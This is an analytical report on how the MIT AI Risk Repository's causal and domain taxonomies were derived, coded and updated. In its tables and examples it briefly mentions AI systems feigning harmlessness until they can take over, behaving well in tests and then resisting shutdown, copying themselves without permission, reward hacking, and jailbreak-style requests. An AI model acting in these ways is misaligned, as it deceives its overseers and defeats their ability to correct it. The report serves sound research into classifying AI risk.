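To make both taxonomies, the team used best-fit framework synthesis, a review method in which researchers start from an existing framework and revise it until it fits their material. Researchers at the University of Sheffield developed it for health reviews with tight deadlines. The MIT and Queensland team applied it in these steps:

1. Choose a published framework that suits the topic reasonably well.
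2. Use its categories to code a sample of the entries.
3. Collect the entries that don't fit and look for common themes.
4. Change the categories and their definitions to make room for those themes.
5. Code another sample, and repeat until the categories are stable.

The method saves time because the borrowed categories usually hold most of the material, so only the rest needs fresh analysis. Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, reviewed 20 studies of people's views on taking aspirin, vitamins and similar products, some of which might prevent bowel cancer. They started from a model of women's attitudes to vitamin supplements from a project in Bolivia. The model's main sequence of feeling a need, deciding, and then using the product fit the studies well. But the studies came mostly from richer countries and contained little about cost or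 access, and the reviewers had to add factors such as age and the physical properties of the pills.

In Carroll and colleagues' work, coders at first put the same material under different themes, and became more consistent only after the team wrote clear definitions. The team warns that even coders who agree with each other may not be using a theme as its original author meant it.

The method's drawback is that the starting framework influences the result. In a commentary on the Sheffield work, *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, Dixon-Woods (2011) warned that reviewers who have invested heavily in a model may unconsciously try to rescue it and neglect evidence that fundamentally challenges it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework creates a particular "lens", and say they tried to limit its effect by coding the exact wording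 of each source. This protects individual entries from misreading, but it does not remove the influence of the chosen columns. If the spreadsheet has a column for deployment, coders must record something about deployment, even when the source's author had no interest in it.

Using several starting frameworks can help. *"Best fit" framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and colleagues, 2013) combined models from five papers to review programs that help employees stop smoking. It found that no single paper would have supplied all the themes. The MIT and Queensland team chose one framework for each taxonomy, and used the 2022 framework by Weidinger and colleagues for the Domain Taxonomy. The team could have combined several high-level frameworks for the Causal Taxonomy, since TASRA was already in its collection.

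### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The team instead started from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into a grid of eight pathways, by cause and by stage. The examples in the table are his. Slattery and colleagues date the paper to 2016, when it appeared at a conference workshop.

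| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer or tester sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a system's goal, so that it tries to maximize cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers extract a complete AI from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a single bit in the hardware |
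| Independently | A self-improving system starts to pursue goals of its own | A superhuman system pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

Slattery and colleagues chose Yampolskiy's taxonomy because it was simple, comprehensive, adequately defined and highly cited. In 2024 they counted 116 citations, the fifth-highest total among the documents they had identified, but by November 2025 it had fallen to 17th. Citations are a weak reason for choosing a framework, because older papers have had longer to collect them. Simplicity is a better reason, because each pathway combines only a cause and a stage, which a coder can often find in a one-sentence description of a risk.

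Yampolskiy's main argument was that AI deliberately designed to be malicious is the most important problem in AI safety, and he did not write his paper as a coding manual. He admitted that a system can acquire dangerous properties at both stages, and that most of the problems he described could fit several categories. For self-improving systems, he found the line between the stages so blurry that he suggested using the periods before and after they reach advanced capabilities instead.

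Yampolskiy's question is also narrower than the repository's subject. For example, a data center can use a lot of electricity without any AI system becoming dangerous. He did mention unemployment as a mild danger, but his grid works better for cases where something goes wrong with a particular system than for slow changes that involve many companies, such as a race to release products before they are safe.

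### Three rounds of revision

Before they began coding, Slattery and colleagues split the eight pathways into separate choices about cause, intent and timing. A cause could be internal to the AI system, external, both or unclear. Intent had five options, including "environmental" for risks with no intentional actor, and timing had four. This draft allowed 80 combinations (4 × 5 × 4).

In the first round, three authors coded a set of entries and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be parts of a cause. They replaced it with "actor", which could be AI, human, or "other and ambiguous". They included "other" because a few risks clearly involved something that was neither human nor AI, such as the aliens mentioned in one paper, which may well have been Yampolskiy's. They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, since coders always used it to show there was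 no actor. They renamed "unclear" as "ambiguous" because a tired coder could easily confuse it with "unintentional".

Two authors coded more entries in the second round. They concluded that most clearly described risks fit one of two main options for each factor, so they kept those two and merged everything else into "Other".

For the third round, the team asked four experts and potential users to review the scheme. One objected that "actor" blurs the difference between an AI agent and an AI tool. The reviewer compared the tool to a gun, which people use to kill but which is not itself an actor. The team changed the word to "entity". Another suggestion was to record severity and probability, which matter to policymakers, but the team left this for future work. The team also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found vague.

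The finished Causal Taxonomy records intent separately from cause, so coders can mark a machine that deceives people to reach a goal as AI and Intentional. Yampolskiy's grid had no separate cell for this kind of risk. He had placed "on purpose" only among external causes, so such a machine went under "independently", which the team's first draft matched with "unintentional".

The division into before and after deployment remained through all three rounds. Yampolskiy may have chosen well, or the division may have remained only because it was in the starting framework, the kind of problem Dixon-Woods warned about. It is hard to tell which, because the same research team chose the framework, tested it and decided when to stop.

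### The nine levels

The finished taxonomy has three levels for each factor. The table follows the definitions of Slattery and colleagues closely.

| Factor | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| Entity | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous |
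| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| Intent | Other | The source does not clearly specify the intent |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment of the AI |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment of the AI model |
| Timing | Other | The source does not clearly specify when the risk occurs |

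Coders choose one of three levels for each of three factors, which gives 27 possible combinations. Eight of these contain no "Other". Coders also use "Other" for a risk that fits more than one level, but the short definitions on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website leave out this rule. A reader who has seen only those definitions would probably take "Other" under Timing to mean that the source was vague.

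The codes record how a source presents a risk. An entry is coded "AI" when its author described an AI system as the main cause, whether or not anyone investigated and found the system responsible.

### Three worked examples

Suppose that source documents describe these three risks:

| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use a language model to write fake news for political gain | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
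| A hiring program that learned from incomplete data ranks women too low when employers use it | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Generative models need large amounts of electricity, cooling water and hardware | Other | Unintentional | Other |

Slattery and colleagues use the fake news example to illustrate Yampolskiy's pathway for deliberate harm after deployment. The example is easy to classify because all three codes follow directly from its description.

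The codes for the hiring program depend on the author's phrasing. If the author had written that developers carelessly chose incomplete data, a coder would probably have marked the risk as Human, Unintentional and Pre-deployment, even though the program and the women it harms would be the same. A user looking for biased hiring systems should therefore search by domain first and treat the causal codes as a record of what each author emphasized.

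For energy use, Slattery and colleagues give only the Timing code, which is "Other" because models use electricity both in training and when people run them. The Entity code in the table is a likely reading, since the description includes no decision by a person or a system. The Intent code is harder to justify. Intentional is defined as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and a company that trains a large model knows it will use a lot of electricity, but using electricity is not its aim.

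In the team's first draft, side effects counted as unintentional. The final definition is less circular, but it no longer separates what people aim at from what they merely foresee. The coding of the first version suggests that this led coders to treat similar harms differently. They marked 87% of the entries on environmental harm as unintentional. Of the entries on inequality and worse jobs, they marked only 8% as unintentional and 52% as intentional. Yet an employer who automates jobs presumably wants lower costs and merely foresees the inequality, much as an AI company foresees its electricity use. Differences in how the sources described these harms may explain some of the gap.

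### Harms that people and AI cause together

A man with chest pains might ask a chatbot for advice, believe its wrong answer and not call an ambulance. In this case, the chatbot gave the answer, the man decided to trust it, and the company may have encouraged him to see the chatbot as a medical adviser. If a source presents the person and the system as causing the harm together, the Entity code is "Other".

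In the first version, "Other" was the most common Entity code for both subdomains of human-computer interaction, which cover overreliance on AI and loss of human autonomy. So the Entity code is least informative for risks that arise from how people and machines affect each other. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that humans and AI systems can cause a risk jointly, but they have no separate code for such risks.

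The "Human" level is also broad, covering a developer who chooses poor data, a customer who misuses a product and a criminal who attacks it. A regulator would need different rules for each of them, and has to read the risk descriptions to tell them apart.

### When does deployment begin?

Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so Slattery and colleagues added the rule that it begins with the first end users. The rule works for a product with a single release date, but many AI systems change after release.

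Suppose a company retrains its chatbot on conversations with customers, and the new version starts to insult people. The fault arose after deployment if "the AI" means the product, which customers were already using, but before deployment if it means the new version, which was still being trained. The definitions do not specify which meaning applies. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the problem of retraining, and a careful coder might again choose "Other".

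Yampolskiy describes an unsafe AI that researchers keep in a laboratory and never intend to deploy, but that escapes with help from hackers. He lists this as a post-deployment danger, but the AI has no end users, so it is hard to call it deployed under the repository's definition.

The phrase "the risk occurs" is ambiguous too, because a fault can exist long before it hurts anyone. Yampolskiy's stages refer to when a system acquires its dangerous properties. Slattery and colleagues follow him when they give vulnerabilities from coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, although an attacker might exploit them years after release. But their coders marked most of the first version's entries on unfair discrimination as post-deployment, even though such bias often begins in the training data. A company that filters for pre-deployment risks to decide what to check before a launch would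 miss many faults it could have caught then.

### What "Other" can mean

"Other" under Entity can mean that people and AI cause a risk together, that something else causes it (such as a cosmic ray), or that the source doesn't make the cause clear. Under Intent and Timing, it can mean that both main options apply or that the source gives too little information.

Slattery and colleagues give an example of each meaning for Timing. They assign the code to "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" because the phrase doesn't indicate when the risk occurs. They also assign it to the description of energy use, where the timing is fairly clear, because the risk spans both phases. The team's first draft had separate codes for these cases, "unclear" and "both", but the team removed them in the second round of revision. As a result, readers can't count the risks that span both phases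 from the Timing column alone.

The team defends the simpler scheme as more efficient and says that most clearly described risks fit one of the two main options. Slattery and colleagues also criticize earlier taxonomies for having categories that overlap, leave gaps or multiply unnecessarily. The Causal Taxonomy avoids overlaps and gaps, but partly because "Other" includes every risk that doesn't fit the main options. The team is right that 80 combinations would have been hard to apply consistently, especially with one coder for each entry. Still, separating "both" from "unclear" in each factor would have given 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 4), and a coder would have chosen among only four options at a time.

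Slattery and colleagues say that their analysis offers particular perspectives on AI risks, not a complete picture. This is a reasonable defense of a search tool, because users can open any entry and read the original description. Users who need finer distinctions can add a column that separates "both" from "unclear".

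## What do the seven domains and 24 subdomains cover?

Six of the seven domains in the Domain Taxonomy still closely follow its starting point, the 2022 framework for language models by Weidinger and colleagues.

### What the starting framework left out

The 2022 framework lists 20 risks in six areas. It presents ten, such as hate speech, as already observed and the other ten, such as help with fraud, as anticipated. Slattery and colleagues chose it partly because it and its sister papers were among the most cited in their collection. They also found that its areas, such as privacy and misinformation, were common in other lists. One of the sister papers, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), has nearly the same six areas. By November 2025 it had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar, more than any other source document in the collection. Where the papers described the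 same risk, the coders drew on all the descriptions.

The framework mainly covered the ways a language model's text can harm people, so it had no obvious place for a risk such as a self-driving car failing in fog. The entries that most often didn't fit were about failures and limits of AI systems, security weaknesses in them, and problems of competition and governance. The table shows where the MIT and Queensland team put these entries, along with smaller differences between the old and new lists.

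| Area in the 2022 framework | Domain now | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | 1. Discrimination & toxicity | Hate speech became one kind of toxic content |
| Information hazards | 2. Privacy & security | New subdomain for security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation harms | 3. Misinformation | New subdomain for the loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious uses | 4. Malicious actors & misuse | Weapons and mass harm joined cyberattacks |
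| Human-computer interaction harms | 5. Human-computer interaction | New subdomain for loss of autonomy |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | New subdomains for competition and governance failure |
| None | 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | Entirely new |

The team reached this structure in three rounds, using the same synthesis method as for the Causal Taxonomy. Alexander Saeri coded 100 entries, then another 100, then the remaining 577 of the first version's 777, and discussed the results with co-authors after each round. The first round produced the seventh domain and most of the new subdomains. After the second, the team rewrote labels that suited only language models, changing "Lower performance for some languages and social groups" to "Unequal performance across groups". After the third, the team split the subdomain on AI systems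 with goals of their own, which had mixed what such systems do with what they can do.

Lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight, briefly had their own subdomain in the seventh domain but are now part of the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that these weapons can malfunction and cause unintended harm, but in most cases attribute the risk to the people who control the weapons.

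One person did the coding in all three rounds, so the categories had to work only for that person while the team was designing them. The seventh domain is less unified than the others because it began as a category for entries that didn't fit anywhere else. It includes both cars that fail in fog and the possible suffering of AI systems.

### The 24 subdomains

The definitions below are shortened from Slattery and colleagues. Most examples are adapted from cases in their longer descriptions, and the rest are illustrations. The numbers come from the 2026 paper.

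| Subdomain | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI treats or portrays people unfairly, often because of race, gender or another sensitive trait | A bank's system wrongly rejects mortgage applicants from one ethnic group |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI shows users harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate material | A chatbot repeats hate speech it learned from social media |
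| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | AI works less well for some groups than for others | A model that learned mostly from English text makes more mistakes in Swahili |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | AI leaks sensitive information, or infers it without consent | A model reveals a stranger's home address from its training data |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers can exploit weaknesses in AI systems, the tools for building them or their hardware | A user words a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules |
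| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI inadvertently produces or spreads falsehoods | A chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared view of the facts | Two neighbors get their news from AI assistants and no longer agree on who won an election |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | People use AI to manipulate politics, public opinion or behavior | A government uses AI to find and delete criticism |
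| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | People use AI to attack computers, to develop weapons or to cause harm on a large scale | Someone with little coding experience gets a model to write malware |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People use AI to gain a personal advantage over others | A scammer clones a daughter's voice and asks her father for money |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust AI too much or become dependent on it | A person in a mental health crisis uses a chatbot as a therapist and gets destructive advice |
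| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand important decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce their control | A man lets an AI system choose his career and loses the habit of deciding for himself |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | The owners of powerful AI gain a disproportionate share of power and resources | A few companies own all the most valuable AI systems |
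| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | AI removes jobs, makes them worse or widens social gaps | Workers accept lower pay because AI could replace them |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI imitates creative work and makes human skill less valued | An image generator sells cheap pictures in a living illustrator's style |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems | A company skips safety tests to launch before a rival |
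| 6.5 Governance failure | Laws and oversight fail to keep up with AI | No law settles who must pay when an AI system causes an accident |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Building and running AI damages the environment | A data center uses scarce water for cooling |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | A system acts against what its designers or users want, or against ethical standards | A system behaves well during tests and resists shutdown after release |
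| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI has abilities that make mass harm more likely | A model is able to copy itself to other computers without permission |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI fails at its task or becomes unreliable when conditions change | A self-driving car that learned in sunshine fails in snow |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | People cannot understand or explain how AI reaches its decisions | An auditor cannot find out why a program refused a loan |
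| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | People may mistreat AI systems that can feel | A company treats a sentient system as an object |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI systems cause harm through their interactions with each other | Pricing programs at rival shops learn to keep prices high |

These categories differ in kind. Environmental harm is a type of damage, lack of robustness is a technical cause, and the subdomains on malicious actors depend on someone's intent. One event can therefore fit several categories, so a user has to know how the team distinguishes them.

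### Discrimination and bad advice

Unfair discrimination is about how an AI system treats or portrays people, while unequal performance is about how well it works for them. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI risks large companies publicly acknowledge, illustrates unequal performance with a hospital whose image model for diagnosing skin cancer is less accurate on darker skin.

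Unequal performance is harder to separate from discrimination when poor accuracy leads to unfair treatment. If a face recognition system makes more mistakes with members of one ethnic group, police who rely on it may arrest more innocent people from that group. The underlying fault is unequal performance, but Slattery and colleagues list misidentification and unjust arrest under discrimination. Both subdomains are therefore relevant to someone researching face recognition.

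Toxic content includes hazardous advice as well as insults and pornography. If a chatbot tells a depressed user to stop taking prescribed medicine, a coder might choose toxic content when the source document emphasizes that the advice is dangerous, or false information when it emphasizes that the advice is wrong. Overreliance is the better choice if the document is mainly about users who trust chatbots too much.

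### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Privacy risks can be accidental or deliberate. Slattery and colleagues give the example of Samsung employees who accidentally leaked confidential material to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for help with their code. They also include some deliberate attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Their description of security attacks also includes techniques for extracting information from models, so theft of training data could fit in either subdomain.

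AI is the target in the security subdomain and the tool in the malicious actors domain. A thief who tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing account numbers has exploited a weakness in an AI system, so the risk belongs under security. If the thief uses a chatbot to write malware and breaks into the bank's ordinary computers, the risk is a cyberattack, which belongs under malicious actors.

The same distinction explains a second example from Saeri and colleagues, in which fraudsters could cost a retailer money by exploiting weaknesses in the image model it uses to process returned goods. Saeri and colleagues treat this as a security vulnerability, even though it is fraud in the everyday sense, because the fraud subdomain covers using AI to deceive other people, not deceiving the AI itself.

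The subdomain also covers security weaknesses outside the model, including faults in code libraries, in outside services that the model connects to and in the graphics chips that run it. A company that tests only its chatbot's answers is therefore checking for only some of the subdomain's risks.

### Misinformation and disinformation

The misinformation domain covers falsehoods that AI spreads by accident, as opposed to disinformation, which is deliberate. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* attributes accidental falsehoods partly to models learning from statistical patterns in text, which are a poor guide to what is true. Slattery and colleagues add causes such as outdated information and training that encourages a model to flatter its users.

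The misinformation and disinformation subdomains differ mainly in intent, which the Causal Taxonomy already records in a separate column. If a chatbot relies on an old web page and tells a voter that the polls close at six, when they close at eight, that is misinformation. If a political campaign uses AI to send the same claim to thousands of its opponents' supporters, that is disinformation. In either case, a voter who believes the claim may miss the election.

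The coders did not apply this distinction perfectly. They marked 9% of the entries on false or misleading information as intentional, although that subdomain covers only AI systems that mislead people inadvertently. Some of these entries may concern AI systems that deceive people to reach a goal, since the coders attributed nearly half of them to AI. Anyone studying deliberate deception may therefore need to look in both domains.

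The other misinformation subdomain, on the loss of consensus reality, is about society as a whole. Its short definition refers to false information that AI tailors to each person, but the longer description also covers people seeing only news and opinions that match their beliefs. By that description, an assistant that gave only accurate information could still contribute to the problem by leaving out some news stories.

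Within the domain of malicious actors, the disinformation subdomain covers influence over politics and the public, and the fraud subdomain covers personal gain. Slattery and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or money. They describe phishing with cloned voices under disinformation but put impersonation for money under fraud, so a user interested in scams has reason to check both subdomains.

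These two subdomains cover some things that are hard to guess from their names. The disinformation subdomain includes surveillance and censorship, which need not involve false statements. The fraud subdomain includes student plagiarism and fake sexual images of real people.

### Overreliance and loss of autonomy

The two subdomains of human-computer interaction overlap even in their definitions. The definition of overreliance includes compromised autonomy as a possible effect, and loss of autonomy is the other subdomain.

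One way to tell overreliance from loss of autonomy is to ask whether the harm would remain if the AI system always gave good answers. An investor who loses her savings on a chatbot's bad tip has relied on it too much, and a better tip would have prevented the loss. Someone who lets an AI system decide what he eats, how he spends his money and whom he marries may lose control of his life even if every decision is sensible, so his case fits loss of autonomy better.

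This test doesn't work for emotional dependence. A lonely person may stop seeing friends because a chatbot is such good company, and a better chatbot could make this worse. Slattery and colleagues still discuss this kind of withdrawal under overreliance.

Loss of autonomy also covers people who never chose to hand over a decision. If a welfare office lets a program decide who receives payments, and there is no practical way to challenge it, applicants lose some control over their lives even if they never trusted AI. Whole societies can also lose autonomy when many organizations automate their decisions to save money or keep up with competitors.

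### Work, power and the environment

Two subdomains in the sixth domain include inequality in their definitions. Power centralization covers who owns AI and who can benefit from it, so it applies to people who cannot afford a subscription or whose language a system handles badly. The employment subdomain covers jobs, pay and working conditions, including those of the low-paid workers whom AI companies hire in large numbers for small online tasks.

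The subdomain on the devaluation of human effort covers copyright, though this isn't obvious from its name. It includes models that learn from protected works without permission or imitate a style without copying any one work. Slattery and colleagues also discuss the replacement of creative work here, even though an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has suffered a decline in employment too. They include cultural harm, such as an AI system borrowing from the art of Aboriginal Australians without regard for its symbolic meaning.

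Competitive dynamics and governance failure often occur together. When a company releases a system early to beat a rival, the pressure to hurry is a competitive risk. If the law did not require testing, that is also a governance failure. Slattery and colleagues attribute governance failures to unclear liability, slow lawmaking and regulators who know much less about AI systems than the companies that build them.

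Environmental harm is easier to distinguish from neighboring subdomains. It covers the electricity and water that AI uses, the resulting emissions, and the mining of metals for AI hardware.

### Misuse, misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities

The hardest categories to separate are misuse by people, AI systems that pursue their own goals (7.1) and AI systems with dangerous capabilities (7.2), because all three can involve the same abilities. An AI system that is good at hacking could help a criminal or use the skill for a goal of its own. The skill is also a reason for concern before anyone knows how the system will use it.

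*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives a working rule for part of this problem. A harm belongs under cyberattacks and weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, a system with the wrong goals or an accident.

The rule does not cover 7.1, but the team's reason for splitting that subdomain separates it from 7.2. Actions a system takes against people's wishes belong in 7.1, and its capabilities belong in 7.2. The table applies these distinctions to invented cases involving a power company.

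| What happens | Best subdomain |
|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into the company's network | 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons |
| A model breaks into the network to get computing power for a goal that nobody gave it | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals |
| Testers discover that a new model could break into such networks | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities |
| The company's own model misjudges demand in a heat wave and causes a blackout | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
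| A criminal feeds that model false data to cause a blackout | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks |

Real descriptions are often less clear. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon could plausibly belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They published their rule in June 2026, after the team had coded the entries in the current version, so existing codes may not always follow it.

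In the causal codes, the coders attributed 76% of the entries on cyberattacks and weapons to humans, but 90% of those on dangerous capabilities (7.2) and 74% of those in 7.1 to AI. This suggests that they kept misuse by people fairly distinct from the other two. The codes are less useful for telling 7.1 from 7.2, because "AI" with "Intentional" is the most common combination in both. A user interested in loss of control over AI should search both subdomains.

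Subdomain 7.1 includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot might earn its reward by covering the dirt sensor instead of removing the dirt. A system does not need to be conscious, or even very capable, to fall under 7.1. A robot that tries to clean and fails belongs under lack of capability or robustness.

That subdomain is very broad. Slattery and colleagues include systems that lack a skill, meet conditions unlike those in training, receive corrupted input or contain a design error. They count moral reasoning as a skill, and give the example of a hospital program that schedules patients efficiently but cannot take fairness into account. The subdomain can therefore include both that program and a self-driving car that fails in snow.

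Lack of transparency is a different problem, because a system may work well even when nobody can explain its decisions. Without an explanation, users find it harder to notice and correct mistakes, and regulators find it harder to decide who is responsible.

AI welfare is the only subdomain in which AI systems are the possible victims. Slattery and colleagues put it in the safety domain, arguing that "safety" can cover the interests of AI systems as well as those of humans. The last subdomain, multi-agent risks, was added after the first version. It covers AI systems that may each be safe alone but cause harm together.

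### One code for each entry

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several domains, but their coders gave each entry only the domain and subdomain they judged most relevant. This keeps the database simple and prevents an entry from counting twice, though it hides the other subjects the entry covers.

For example, the description of PromptRiskDB's *Abuse & Misuse* entry includes deepfakes, automated cyberattacks and invasive surveillance, but its only subdomain is cyberattacks and weapons. Users who filter for surveillance or look for deepfakes under fraud will miss it.

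In the Causal Taxonomy, coders use "Other" when a risk fits both main options, which at least partly warns readers that the risk was hard to classify. The Domain Taxonomy has no equivalent, so readers can't tell an entry that fits only one subdomain from one that could have gone into four.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the repository's entries into the seven domains. Its choices matched the repository team's for 83% of the entries.

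Rao and colleagues examined the mismatches and concluded that many were not really errors. One entry describes AI-generated content that can spread false information, cause discrimination and leak private data. The team had put it under discrimination and toxicity, and the model put it under misinformation. Privacy would also have been a reasonable choice.

The result is reassuring about the broad domains, because a system given only the written definitions usually reached the same answer as the team. It is weaker evidence about the 24 subdomains, because many of the difficult boundaries are between them.

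Other researchers have used the taxonomy without the one-code rule. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by AI committees in US states, assigned each risk to one or more subdomains. It then compared the percentage of reports that mention a risk with the percentage of the repository's source documents that do. The comparison is slightly uneven because a single passage in a committee report can count toward several subdomains, while a repository entry counts toward only one, so the reports may seem to cover more.

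In their study of companies, Saeri and colleagues also allowed several labels for each passage. They measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If one coder marks privacy and fraud and the other marks only privacy, the similarity is 1/2. The average for pairs of human coders ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. Coders who can choose several labels don't have to pick a single best category, but they can still disagree about which categories apply.

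The team has described the categories inconsistently. In the study of companies, Saeri and colleagues write that the subdomains are "designed to be mutually exclusive", meaning that no risk should belong to more than one. In their 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues write that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that risks can span several subdomains. The second description fits the data better, because the risks overlap even though the coding rule gives each entry only one place.

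### Conflicting numbers and names

Citing a subdomain by name as well as number avoids confusion, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website swaps two of the 2026 paper's numbers. In the paper, cyberattacks and weapons are 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. The paper's 2024 version has the same order, and the study of companies also numbers fraud 4.3.

The spreadsheet very probably follows the paper's numbering. PromptRiskDB, which takes its records from the public data, lists 72 entries under "4.2 > Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Because the label includes both number and name, a user can check the order by looking at any entry in the subdomain.

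The names vary too. For example, Saeri and colleagues shorten "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" to "AI misalignment", and call subdomain 6.3 "Devaluation of human creativity". These names are easier to read in a chart, but searching for them in the spreadsheet's subdomain filter will probably return nothing.

The reversed numbers could cause a more serious mistake. If a security team working from the paper reports that it has dealt with "risk 4.2", meaning malware, a manager who looks up that number on the website will think the company has prepared for scams.

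## How is it kept up to date, and what did each version add?

The MIT and Queensland team has updated the repository three times since August 2024, increasing the number of source documents from 43 to 74. All 31 additions came from people's suggestions. The team ran the database search that started the collection in April 2024 and has not reported running it again.

### From suggestion to entry

Anyone can suggest a document through a form on the project's website or by emailing the project lead. Whenever the team adds a document, it emails the document's authors to ask what else it should consider. Team members also ask experts they meet at talks and roundtables.

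According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, at least one reviewer checks each suggestion against the original review's inclusion rules, and the team records the decision publicly in the spreadsheet. Since version 2, one person has both copied out and coded the risks in each accepted document. Slattery and colleagues write in the April 2025 revision of their paper that one person copied out each risk and another coded it, but this probably describes only the first version.

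A single reviewer can therefore decide whether a document enters the repository, and some candidates are the work of the repository paper's own co-authors. Stephen Casper helped write the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which the team added in December 2024, and Risto Uuk led a 2025 paper that the team added the following April. Neither case shows favoritism, and the international report would be an obvious choice whoever had written it. But a second independent reviewer would be a sensible precaution when the team judges its own members' work. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the public record, where they can see which documents the team rejected.

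### How many suggestions succeed

From May 2024 to March 2025, people suggested 44 documents and the team accepted 22. From then until December 2025, people suggested 78 and the team accepted 9. The acceptance rate fell from 50% to about 12%, while suggestions rose from about four a month to about nine.

The fall could have happened without the team becoming stricter. Experts had probably named the best-known missing documents in the first year. As the repository became better known, more people may also have suggested papers without knowing the rules. For example, a hospital worker might reasonably suggest a list of risks from medical AI, which the team would have to refuse because it covers only one sector.

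The first 22 additions raised the share of documents from governments, international bodies and nonprofits, which produced 9 of them, compared with 6 of the original 43. The additions did less to widen the geographical range. By April 2025, 18 documents had corresponding authors in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom, 9 in China and 8 in Germany. China had gained only one document since the first version, and the team's list of countries still included none in Africa.

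### The four versions

The table combines the version history from MIT AI Risk Initiative with the exact totals in successive editions of the paper.

| Version | Date | Documents | Total entries | Entries added, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | about 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | about 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | about 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | about 200 |

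**Version 2** added several official documents, including a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers the risks of generative AI and actions to address each one. It also added the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from a Chinese standards committee, which separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in how people apply it. Because both are in one spreadsheet, users can compare how American and Chinese authorities describe the same risk.

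The same update added *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), by Yi Zeng and colleagues, who built a taxonomy of more than 300 categories from the policies of 16 AI developers and from regulations in the United States, the European Union and China. The whole update added only about that many entries from 13 documents, so the team probably copied only the broader levels of the taxonomy. Readers who need its finer distinctions can find them in the original paper.

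A less expected addition was *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023), by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker. They separate intentional harms from unintentional ones, and divide the intentional harms into those society accepts and those it condemns. AI that helps a factory farm keep more animals in less space might be an accepted harm, and a poacher's use of AI to find rhinos a condemned one. Coghlan and Parker also include benefits that animals miss because nobody develops AI to help them. This stretches the repository's definition of risk, which requires an "unfortunate occurrence", because a missed benefit is something good that does not occur.

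**Version 3** added about 600 entries from nine new documents, an average of more than 60 per document, compared with about 18 in the first version. They made up 14% of the documents in the collection but supplied roughly a third of its entries. A user who compares entry counts from before and after April 2025 could easily mistake the addition of a few very detailed lists for a change in what researchers worry about.

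One of the nine was *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, added alongside a new subdomain that raised the total from 23 to 24. Another was the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the successor to the interim report that the team had added four months earlier. The repository kept both, so a risk that appears in both editions can have two entries from one continuing project.

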